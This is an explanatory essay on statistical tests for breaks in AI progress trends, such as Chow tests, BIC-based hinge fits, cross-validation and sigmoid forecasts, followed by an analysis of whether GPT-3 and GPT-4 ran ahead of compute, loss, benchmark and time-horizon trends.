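A model that beats its forecast is unusual, but a single model can't show whether the trend has changed. After several more releases, an analyst can fit the scores with and without a break in the trend and compare the two fits. The fit with a break always matches the scores at least as well, because it has more parameters. How much better it must be to indicate a change depends largely on what the analyst decided before looking at the data.

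### Breaks with a known date

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, suits a break whose date the analyst knows in advance, such as the start of Italy's smoking ban. The analyst fits one straight line to all the models and adds up the squared distances between the scores and the line. Call this total *S*₁. The analyst then fits separate lines to the models before and after the date, which gives a smaller total, *S*₂, and calculates

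*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − *m*)]

Here *k* is the number of coefficients that may change (two, the level and the slope), *m* is the total number in both lines (four), and *n* is the number of models. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the scatter that remains. If nothing changed, *F* is usually near 1.

Suppose the analyst tests for a break between models E and F in the invented series A to H. The three versions of the series differ only in G and H.

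| Series | G and H | *S*₁ (one line) | *S*₂ (two lines) | *F* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 131, 134 | 79.1 | 28.2 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| Jump | 138, 143 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| Change of slope | 146, 159 | 191.6 | 24.0 | 14.0 | 0.016 |

The p-value is the probability of an *F* at least this large if the trend had not changed, and researchers conventionally report a break when it is below 5%. Only the series whose slope changed meets that threshold. The series with a real eight-point jump has a lower *F* than the series in which model F was a fluke, so with eight models the test can't distinguish a real jump from a fluke.

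When only one or two new models exist, the analyst has too few points to fit a second line. Chow's other test, the predictive-failure test, covers this case. The analyst fits a line to the old models only and checks whether the new ones fall further from it than chance would explain. The prediction intervals for o1 and GPT-5 were essentially this check.

Both tests need a date chosen without looking at the scores. The econometrician Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists pick 1974 as the date of a break in economic growth because they know that growth slowed afterwards, so a standard test of that date is invalid. September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, has the same problem. The arrival of a new kind of model makes it a natural date to test, but analysts also chose it knowing that scores rose quickly afterwards.

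### Breaks with an unknown date

An analyst who doesn't know the date of the break can calculate *F* for every possible date and take the largest. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but the threshold for statistical significance wasn't known until the early 1990s, when Donald Andrews and others worked it out. In the scatter series above, the five possible breaks, from just after B to just after F, give *F* values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 3.6 and 0.9. The largest is for a break just after E, which is also the date a reader would probably pick from the plot.

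The search tends to pick dates that look like breaks by chance, so the test statistic has to exceed a higher threshold. Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) give a 1% threshold of 12.16 for a test of one coefficient. The threshold for a date chosen beforehand is 6.63. Hansen also recommends searching only between 15% and 85% of the way through the data, since estimates based on a few points at either end are misleading.

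Even the higher thresholds are too lenient for small samples. Hansen tested quarterly US growth data from 1960 to 2011 and found a largest statistic of 27, with a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated many series in which the relationship never changed and ran the same search on each. The largest statistic reached 27 in about 11% of them, so the apparent break was no longer significant. A break in the volatility of growth remained significant when tested by simulation.

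That example had about 200 observations, whereas a series of record-setting AI models may have 13. The published thresholds also assume that the explanatory variable doesn't trend over time, but in a trend line that variable is the date. An analyst of AI progress should therefore use simulation instead of the published tables. This means generating a thousand series from a single straight line with realistic scatter, finding the largest *F* in each, and seeing where the largest *F* from the real series ranks among them.

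The search is weakest at the end of the series, where people want to use it. With 13 models, Hansen's 15% rule excludes a break that starts with the newest model. Andrews proposed a separate test for this case, which compares how far the newest observations miss the trend line with the misses in every earlier stretch of the same length. But even if nothing has changed, the newest of 13 models has about a 1 in 13 (8%) chance of having the largest miss, so a record miss is only modest evidence of a change in a series this short.

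Finding a break is also easier than dating it. For the possible break in US growth, Hansen got a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982 from one standard method and an interval of 1981 to 2011 from another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024 on the ECI and in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. The first reasoning models came out between those two dates, so an analyst can't use a gap of a few months between an event and the fitted breakpoint to rule that event in or out as the cause.

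### A straight line or a hinge

Many analyses of AI progress use segmented regression, in which two straight lines meet at a hinge and software chooses the hinge's date. To decide whether the hinge is worth having, analysts often compare the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of the two fits:

BIC = *n* × ln(*S*/*n*) + *p* × ln(*n*)

Here *S* is the sum of squared errors and *p* is the number of fitted coefficients. The first term falls as the fit improves, the second rises as the model becomes more complex, and the model with the lower total is preferred. A hinge adds two coefficients, the new slope and the date of the change.

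With 13 models, the hinge's two extra coefficients add 2 × ln 13, or about 5.1, to its BIC. The hinge has the lower BIC, and is therefore preferred, only if its squared error is less than 13^(−2/13), or about 67%, of the straight line's. If the straight line has a squared error of 30, its BIC is 16.0. A hinge with an error of 20 has a lower BIC, 15.9, while one with an error of 21 has a higher BIC, 16.5.

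A narrow lead like the first is weak evidence. Half the difference between two BICs is roughly the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better fit, so a lead of 0.14 means odds of about 1.07 to 1. BIC also doesn't control the rate of false alarms. In a series of 13 models, chance alone would cut the error by a third about 5% of the time if the date were fixed beforehand. A drop that large happens more often when the software can pick the best of many dates, so an analyst who relies on BIC will accept a hinge more readily than one who uses the largest-*F* test.

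The required cut depends heavily on the number of data points.

| Data points | 6 | 13 | 30 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in squared error needed for a hinge | 45% | 33% | 20% | 4% |

The last column shows the danger of turning a dozen releases into a daily series. BIC counts the 300 days as 300 independent observations, so it favors a hinge for almost any bend.

### Predicting models outside the fit

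A more demanding check is to hide the later models, fit each curve to the earlier ones, and see which curve best predicts the hidden scores. Extra coefficients don't automatically help, because a curve that bends to follow noise predicts badly. METR used a similar check on the curves it uses to calculate time horizons, hiding one family of tasks at a time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that giving all models the same steepness predicted the hidden results better than the standard version, which gives each model its own.

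For trends over time, the usual method is expanding-window cross-validation. The analyst fits the trend to the earliest few models, forecasts what comes next, adds one model to the fit and repeats. The table uses this method to compare a straight line with a quadratic curve on the invented series with the change of slope.

| Fitted to | Forecast for | Actual score | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
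| A to E | F | 133 | 125.0 | 118.0 |
| A to F | G | 146 | 135.3 | 138.5 |
| A to G | H | 159 | 147.6 | 157.0 |

The straight line's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10.1 points, slightly more than the quadratic's 9.8. But without model H, the straight line's error would be 9.4 points, well below the quadratic's 11.9.

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI ran this procedure on its eight curves and four measures of capability. It began each fit with at least four or five data points, which for the ECI meant the models released up to June 2024. It then calculated forecast errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error in advance as its main metric.

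To see how much each result depended on individual models, Epoch AI removed one model at a time and checked whether a different curve won. With daily data, it removed a block of 10% of the days instead. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test". The method identifies curves that are close to the best, but it gives no p-value and doesn't estimate how often steady progress would produce the same ranking by luck. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures.

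The test also hides models only from the software. The analysts had already seen the whole history when they chose the curves and thought of treating reasoning models separately. A forecast of models that don't exist yet avoids this problem, but the analyst has to wait to check it.

### Forking paths

Suppose progress is perfectly steady and an analyst runs 20 independent tests for a break, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

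Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be too low even when a researcher runs only one test, if the choice of test depended on the data. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the study's theory, and so would an effect only among women. A researcher who sees an effect among men and tests only that would have run a different test if the data had come out differently. The p-value is too low because it doesn't account for those other possible tests.

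The same thing happens easily when a new AI model comes out. If its programming scores are far above the trend and its general index is close to it, an analyst may reasonably test programming because it matters most to AI research. If the index had stood out instead, the analyst could just as reasonably have tested that because it covers more.

Epoch AI's four measures, four ways of preparing the data and five forecast horizons already make 80 possible analyses. An analyst could also start the trend with LLaMA-65B, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and date o3 to its demonstration or its release, which raises the total to 480. A choice of eight curves raises it to 3,840. These analyses share most of their data, so their results tend to agree, and the chance of a false alarm is lower than it would be for hundreds of independent tests. But it is still higher than the 5% the analyst would report. Epoch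 AI reduced the problem by running all four versions of its data and reporting whether the conclusions held.

### Few models, linked models and uncertain scores

The standard tests assume that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others'. Successive frontier models often share a base model, training data or a company's methods, so several in a row can be above the line for one reason. An analyst who treats them as separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. The problem is most extreme with daily data. Copying each point of the jump series 30 times would multiply every sum of squared errors by 30 and add no information, but it would raise *F* from 2.9 to about 169.

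Shocks to progress may also be permanent. When a company finds a better training method, later models usually keep it, so one lucky discovery raises the scores that follow. Economists call such a series a unit-root process, in which each value is the previous value plus a typical gain and a random shock. A straight line fitted to such a series will often seem to have a break even if the typical gain never changed. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish unit-root series from broken trends as one of three major advances in the field, but a dozen AI models provide very little data for those tests.

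The scores are also uncertain, but the Chow test treats them as exact. Errors that are independent across models add scatter, which hides real breaks. Errors that grow with capability can make the trend appear to break when it hasn't. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and generally affect other models less. A 35% cut is about 0.6 doublings, or four months of progress at METR's long-run rate. The choice of curve alone can therefore bend the end of the trend.

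An analyst can allow for random errors by repeatedly drawing each score from its interval and counting how often the break still appears. This works less well for errors that the models share. METR calculates each model's interval separately, although the models attempt largely the same tasks, so separate draws would not capture an error in a task's estimated length that raises several strong models' scores at once.

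### How the curve decides the forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. To these they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

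*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, *d* is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and γ is the ceiling. Growth speeds up until the inflection point and slows afterwards. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

On such a curve, the value at the inflection point is half the ceiling. METR had measured GPT-5, released two months after the inflection date, at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the fitted curve was typically within about five minutes of the data. The curve therefore implied that horizons would level off below about five hours. The upper end of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 5 hours 50 minutes, which is above that ceiling.

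The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two curves were fitted to different quantities. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons in minutes, so predicting 10 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon adds 25 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds 188. A few recent models therefore determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting.

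Their second model describes the horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. Fitted to the same 15 models, it puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026, a year later than the simple sigmoid's. They also prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. This is their best argument, because it explains how a plateau could follow years of apparently exponential growth if developers stopped finding new techniques. It also means we can't tell from past growth when the plateau will come.

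The simple sigmoid failed quickly. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a very wide interval, but added it to its public page on 19 December 2025, too late for the data that Ge and colleagues used. On 20 February, about two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it estimates at about 12 hours after the March correction to its fitting procedure. Part of the gap between that estimate and the sigmoid's ceiling comes from METR's larger task suite, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same amount puts it just under eight hours, still well short of Opus 4.6's estimate. Even the lower end of the interval for an early Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, is above the raised ceiling.

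These results don't rule out that growth will eventually level off. The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so measurements from the spring can't distinguish between the two. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

METR had warned that a logistic curve (another name for this kind of sigmoid) is unreliable before growth has visibly slowed, because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. Suppose that three models, released at equal intervals, have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The horizon doubles each time, so a logistic curve through the three points has no finite ceiling. If the third horizon is 3.9 hours instead of 4, the ceiling is 40 hours, and if it is 3.8 hours, the ceiling is 20. METR's estimates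 for a single model are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a measurement error far too small to notice can change the forecast from endless growth to a plateau.

Better statistics don't remove the difficulty of telling whether a trend has changed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the horizons and the trend together, so that uncertainty about the horizons carries over into the trend. It fits four curves to METR's data through GPT-5.2 (December 2025): steady exponential growth, two in which growth speeds up, and one in which it levels off. All four fit about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others all get there eventually. METR's Thomas Kwa objected that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves. In reply, the curves were refitted to all the data, and they still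 performed about equally.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the Wharton team's curve, along with repeated forecasts that solar power's growth would slow, as examples of plateaus predicted too early. For an analyst who knows nothing about what drives a trend, it suggests the rule of thumb that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. If the current trend began in 2019, seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But if it began with the change of slope that Epoch AI dates to 2024, the same formula gives 50%, so this rule also depends on the analyst's view of earlier breaks.

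### Choosing the test before the release

The easiest remedy is to preregister the test, which means writing it down before the model comes out. For the ECI, the preregistration would specify the version of the index, the models in the baseline, the shape of the trend line, the prediction interval and the number of later releases needed before calling a break a change of slope. The version matters because Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, and a threshold chosen under one method may not suit the other.

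When a model is already out, the analyst can run every defensible analysis and publish all the results. FORRT's *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry from a project that promotes open research practices, links the problem to two techniques for doing this, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. A specification curve orders the estimates from all the analyses by size and marks which choices produced each one. If a speed-up appears in 70 of Epoch AI's 80 combinations, readers can see whether the ten exceptions share a measure or a forecast horizon. The 80 results overlap, so 70 out of 80 is not a probability, but it is much more informative than one chosen result.

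An analyst who finds a breakpoint on the ECI can test the same date on separate data with an ordinary Chow test, which is valid there because the date wasn't chosen from the scores being tested. METR's time horizons are a poor choice for this because the ECI includes them. An August 2026 note by METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush uses more independent evidence, public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records have their own errors because they depend on how many people are searching and what they choose to publish, but a badly timed benchmark task can't create a false breakpoint in them.

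## GPT-3 and GPT-4: what the compute, loss and benchmark records show

GPT-3 (May 2020) and GPT-4 (March 2023) predate most of the data needed to test for a trend break. The standard ECI series starts with GPT-4, and METR measured both models' time horizons only years after their release. The remaining records are partial and cover each model's training compute, how well it predicted text, and its scores on the benchmarks of its day. OpenAI published a good deal about GPT-3 but very little about GPT-4, so the GPT-3 figures are much more certain.

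### How much compute each model took

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | OpenAI's paper on the model |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | six operations per parameter per token |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate |
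| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate |

The compute estimates are rough. OpenAI never reported how many passes it made over GPT-2's training text. Epoch AI assumes 20, and other papers give figures from 12 to 100. GPT-3 therefore used about 30 to 270 times as much compute as GPT-2, with a central estimate of 160. Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-4's compute from public clues, with much less information than it has for most models. Its central estimate is 68 times GPT-3's compute, with a 90% interval of 26 to 140 times.

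Whether those steps were large for their time depends on how fast the largest training runs were growing. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) fits trends to 333 models released since 2010. Compute for the ten largest runs at any given time grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period and about 4-fold a year after 2018. For the ten largest language models, it grew about 5-fold a year after mid-2020, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 7.3. A more recent Epoch AI estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is also 5-fold a year, with an interval from 4 to 6.

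GPT-4 fits this trend. If the largest run grows 4-fold a year from GPT-3 onwards, it reaches 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and at 5-fold a year it reaches 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is between the two. Some of that agreement is circular, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models used to estimate the growth rate. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis using only models released up to June 2020. Training compute grew 3.2-fold a year across all notable models and 6.9-fold a year at the frontier, which puts the largest run of March 2023 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's whole interval fits inside that range, but the range spans a factor of more than eight, so the check could have detected only a very large departure from the trend.

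Starting from PaLM instead of GPT-3 makes GPT-4 look a little early. Google trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run 11 months later should have used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 times that, which puts it between four and five months ahead of the trend. The interval ranges from two or three months behind to ten months ahead.

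Epoch AI finds that growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models slowed around June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, although the 90% interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and growing very quickly until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, then growing at the same pace as those systems. On that account, the catching up ended with GPT-3. It is unclear from the data whether GPT-3 was also a jump. A fit that allows only a change of slope has a BIC of 136.3, and one that also allows a jump has a BIC of 135.7, which favours the jump at odds of about 1.3 to 1. In cross-validation, the fit without the jump does slightly better.

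Parameter counts allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the guess about GPT-2's compute. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger, quotes OpenAI's own list of earlier record-size models, which runs from 213 million parameters in 2017, through GPT-2's 1.5 billion in February 2019, to the 17 billion of Microsoft's Turing-NLG in February 2020. The count rose elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that pace, the largest model in late May 2020 would have had about 34 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, so it was about eight months early. Measured from 2017, growth was only about fivefold a year. At that slower pace, the largest model in late May 2020 would have had 27 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was nearly 14 months early.

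GPT-3 was roughly a year ahead of the trend in parameter count, but much of that lead disappeared over the next two years. PaLM, released 22 months after GPT-3, had only three times as many parameters, partly because developers had learned to use more of their compute to train on more text.

### GPT-3's loss and the scaling laws of January 2020

Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its compute. Those laws had never met a model this large. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 trained eight models, from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters, and gives this curve for them:

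*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is compute in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Unlike the general form of a scaling law, the formula has no floor, but that makes little difference over this range. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%.

GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the same family, close to GPT-2 in size, used about 27, which gives 2.19. The January paper put the exponent at about 0.050 instead of 0.048. With that older exponent, the 135-fold rise in compute from the small model to GPT-3 gives a forecast loss of 1.71. GPT-3's loss was about 1% higher, slightly worse than forecast.

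Someone who knew GPT-3's compute and trusted the scaling laws could therefore have predicted its loss, and more accurately than someone who knew only its release date. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the record perplexity fell from GPT-2's 35.8 to GPT-3's 20.5. One forecaster who had charted earlier records on that test estimated in 2021 that ordinary progress would have taken another year or two to reach GPT-3's result. OpenAI had increased compute at once by about as much as the field normally did in a year, and loss improved by about a year's worth. The lead in loss is also roughly consistent with GPT-3's lead in parameters, as we would expect if the improvement came from spending more on compute.

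### GPT-3's benchmark scores

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses the benchmark scores of the eight models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to test whether the largest broke the pattern of the other seven. Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead of size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scale.

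The paper's benchmarks fall into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and common sense. Finnveden rescaled each score so that random guessing was 0 and the best plausible performance was 1, then averaged the categories. Most categories improved at similar rates along roughly straight lines, and GPT-3 was in line with the smaller models. On this evidence, GPT-3 didn't "particularly break or accelerate the trend".

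The average in OpenAI's own summary chart does bend upwards at the end, but much of the bend comes from how OpenAI weighted the tasks. Arithmetic, where GPT-3 improved most abruptly, has ten benchmarks, while the typical category has four or five. When every category counts equally, the acceleration is much weaker.

Three tasks did not follow the straight lines. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat for the small models and then rose steeply. Scores on ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models, had only just begun to rise at GPT-3's size. Finnveden thought arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks with a trick to them, so a model that starts to get the trick soon gets nearly everything right. The choice of score also matters most on these tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that GPT-3's arithmetic improves gradually if the scoring gives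 partial credit.

Finnveden's test is weaker than an advance forecast. The curves use data from all eight models, including GPT-3, so the analysis shows that GPT-3 lies on a smooth line with the smaller models, but not that anyone could have drawn that line beforehand. The eight models also share one recipe and one set of training data, so any improvement in the recipe since GPT-2 would have raised the performance of all eight and would not show up in the comparison.

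The post also explains that a model can follow its scaling trend and still be a shock, because sudden increases in spending can cause sudden increases in performance. Finnveden thought GPT-3 was arguably an example.

### The argument over whether GPT-3 was a leap

nostalgebraist's post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, appeared within days of the release and called the model "just a bigger GPT-2". In this view, GPT-2 had been the real advance, because it showed what sheer size could do when hardly anyone knew it. By 2020 several research groups were building larger and larger models of the same design, and any of the last three record-holders deserved the name GPT-3 as much as OpenAI's did.

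OpenAI's main claim for GPT-3 was few-shot learning, the ability to do a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. nostalgebraist was not impressed by the evidence, because on SuperGLUE, a collection of hard language tasks, one example helped but further examples added very little.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded to the complaint that the GPT-3 paper only repeated GPT-2's lesson. He argued that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that scaling up the same design would bring more and more general abilities, and that GPT-3 confirmed this. nostalgebraist agreed that GPT-3 confirmed a familiar, previously untested prediction, but didn't think this made the paper exciting.

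Another commenter, dxu, suspected that nostalgebraist was judging in hindsight and asked what they would have predicted in advance for a 175-billion-parameter model. nostalgebraist answered that the series of ever larger models already implied better text prediction and similar gains on other tasks, with specially trained models still performing better. dxu considered this only the trivial prediction that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree.

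dxu thought the paper mattered mainly for what it implied about few-shot learning in still larger models. nostalgebraist replied that the results for individual tasks didn't show a clear trend towards much better performance. On many tasks, scores had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below those of smaller models trained on the task itself. On others, the results were too noisy to extrapolate. On a third group, including translation and school science questions, larger models were still clearly doing better. nostalgebraist contrasted these mixed results with the loss, which kept falling smoothly up to GPT-3.

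The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) argued that GPT-3 was a leap because it was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network and, to most people's surprise, the returns to size had not diminished. Gwern also urged readers to look at samples of the model's writing, because the standard benchmark graphs give a poor idea of what it is like to use.

Gwern and nostalgebraist disagree less about the data than about what to compare it with. GPT-3 is an expected result if the baseline is the scaling law. But most people in the field in early 2020 believed that making models bigger would soon stop helping, and compared with that belief, a point exactly on the scaling-law line is big news. Those who thought GPT-3 was a leap could add that the smooth loss curve didn't show what the model would be able to do. Nobody had published a forecast that few-shot learning would become useful at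 around 100 billion parameters.

That last objection is a good one, but without dated forecasts of few-shot scores, nobody can show that the scores were surprising either. The predictions by nostalgebraist and the reactions of people who felt astonished all date from after the paper. GPT-3's loss could be checked against a published law, and it fit, but for abilities there was only a general expectation, which each side remembered differently.

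### GPT-4 on the benchmarks that outsiders could check

Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. They had to test the model on benchmarks and rely on third-party estimates of its training compute.

In May 2023, Finnveden added GPT-4 to the 2020 graphs. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that developers were training models that were too large on too little text, so Finnveden redrew the horizontal axis using the newer scaling laws. That change alone implied faster progress, because models trained according to the new laws need less compute to reach a given loss. To place GPT-4 on the axis, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that OpenAI had used that compute as efficiently as Chinchilla's recipe allows.

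OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original graphs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 against the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science questions | above |
| HellaSwag | common sense about everyday events | as expected |
| WinoGrande | which noun a pronoun refers to | below |
| DROP | reading comprehension with arithmetic | below |

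The average was right on the trend. Finnveden had expected it to be a little higher, because GPT-4 should also have benefited from better methods and from training after pretraining, and concluded that GPT-4 was perhaps slightly below trend. However, an average of four benchmarks is noisy, and GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on most of them, which left little room to score above the trend.

The result also depends on the compute estimate. If GPT-4 used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the curves would have forecast lower scores and GPT-4 would look better than expected, whereas at 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP it would look worse. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of GPT-4's improvement came from scale and how much from a better recipe.

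Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), the first version of Owen's study of compute-based forecasts, came out three months after GPT-4. It found that average performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU rose fairly smoothly with compute, which gives some support for expecting a smooth result. A model with about 70 times GPT-3's compute should have been much better on such averages, and GPT-4 was. A sharp improvement is therefore unsurprising, but this comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 improved more than its compute predicted.

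METR's time horizons provide a separate check that doesn't require a compute figure. The time horizon rose 36-fold, from about 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 5 minutes 20 seconds for GPT-4, which is a little over five doublings. At METR's long-run rate, it would have doubled 5.2 times between the two releases, so GPT-4 is almost exactly on the trend extended from GPT-3.

The exact fit is a coincidence, because the estimates for both models are uncertain. The interval for GPT-4's time horizon runs from about two and a half minutes to nearly ten. For GPT-3, METR tested davinci-002, which OpenAI later offered in place of the original. If davinci-002 was better than the original, GPT-3's true horizon was shorter than measured and GPT-4 was ahead of the trend line.

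GPT-3.5, which came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, complicates the result further. METR gave a version of it a horizon of about 36 seconds. If the first GPT-3.5, from March 2022, had the same horizon, then the horizon doubled only twice in the 22 months after GPT-3 and three times in the 12 months before GPT-4. GPT-4 would then have been catching up after slower progress to GPT-3.5, and AI Impacts' method doesn't count catching up as a jump. It would still have looked like a jump to the many people who had started with GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT a few months earlier.

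The same test can't be run on GPT-3, because almost any rate of growth would fit the estimates for it and its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2.5 seconds, with an interval of 0 to 8 seconds, which overlaps GPT-3's interval of 4 to 15 seconds.

### Why the Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle the question

The ECI's standard frontier line can't show whether GPT-4 broke from an earlier trend, because GPT-4 is the first point on that line.

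Epoch AI's extended index, which goes back to December 2021, lets in older models with as few as three benchmark scores. It goes no further because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough results, so it doesn't cover GPT-3 at all. The scores it does have are very uncertain, as Epoch AI's intervals show:

| Model | Release | Extended ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
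| GLaM (Google) | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |

These are the five records up to GPT-4. The four before it fall within 97 days. An analyst who used AI Impacts' method and took the rate from the first to the last of those four would get 55 points a year and a forecast of about 173 for March 2023. GPT-4 fell far below that forecast, and no model in Epoch AI's data had reached such a score by September 2026. Epoch AI fits a rate of about 8 points a year to all records up to April 2024. That rate gives a forecast of 127, one point above GPT-4's score, but GPT-4 is one of the records used to fit it.

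The steep early slope is an artefact of where the data start. Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG came from companies building very large models at about the same time, so the order in which they published is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving. A three-month baseline is too short to support a forecast a year ahead.

The scores are also too imprecise to support fine distinctions. GPT-4 scored seven points higher than GPT-3.5, which is close to an ordinary year's progress, but their intervals overlap from 114.6 to 122.2. The true gain could have been close to zero or more than 20 points.

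### A jump and then a pause, or a smooth trend seen through few releases

The standard index can't show what came before GPT-4, but it shows that no model scored higher for the next 352 days. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, then scored 126.5 against GPT-4's 126.2.

GPT-4 may have arrived early, with the field then needing most of a year to catch up. A straight line through the nine later non-reasoning records, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, rises 10.8 points a year. Extended back to March 2023, it gives 116.3, which puts GPT-4 ten points above the line, or about 11 months ahead. Epoch AI's published line includes GPT-4 and rises more slowly. It puts GPT-4 three points above the trend, about six months ahead, and well inside the prediction interval. Both calculations reverse the usual test by using later models to judge an earlier one, and both assume that the rate after 2023 also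 held before it.

GPT-4's rivals were behind but improving quickly. In the same data, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 114.7 in May 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July. From PaLM 2-L to Claude 3 Opus, the best score outside OpenAI rose by almost 12 points in nine and a half months. Only the record score paused, so much of what looks like a break in the industry's trend may be OpenAI's lead over its competitors.

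METR's measurements also show the pause, but not the jump. GPT-4 was on the trend when it came out, and the models of the following year fell below it. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes, barely longer than GPT-4's 5.4, when the long-run trend implied almost 19. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that length in June 2024, but by then the trend had risen to about 28 minutes.

The other reading is that AI improved steadily and a few irregular releases made it look like a leap and a stall. Three facts support this. The ECI has no score for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, in the middle of the supposed stall, and which Epoch AI estimates used more than twice GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's next models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were cheaper to use, but the ECI doesn't measure price. Most importantly, GPT-4's score is doubtful, because the version from June 2023 scored only 121.9.

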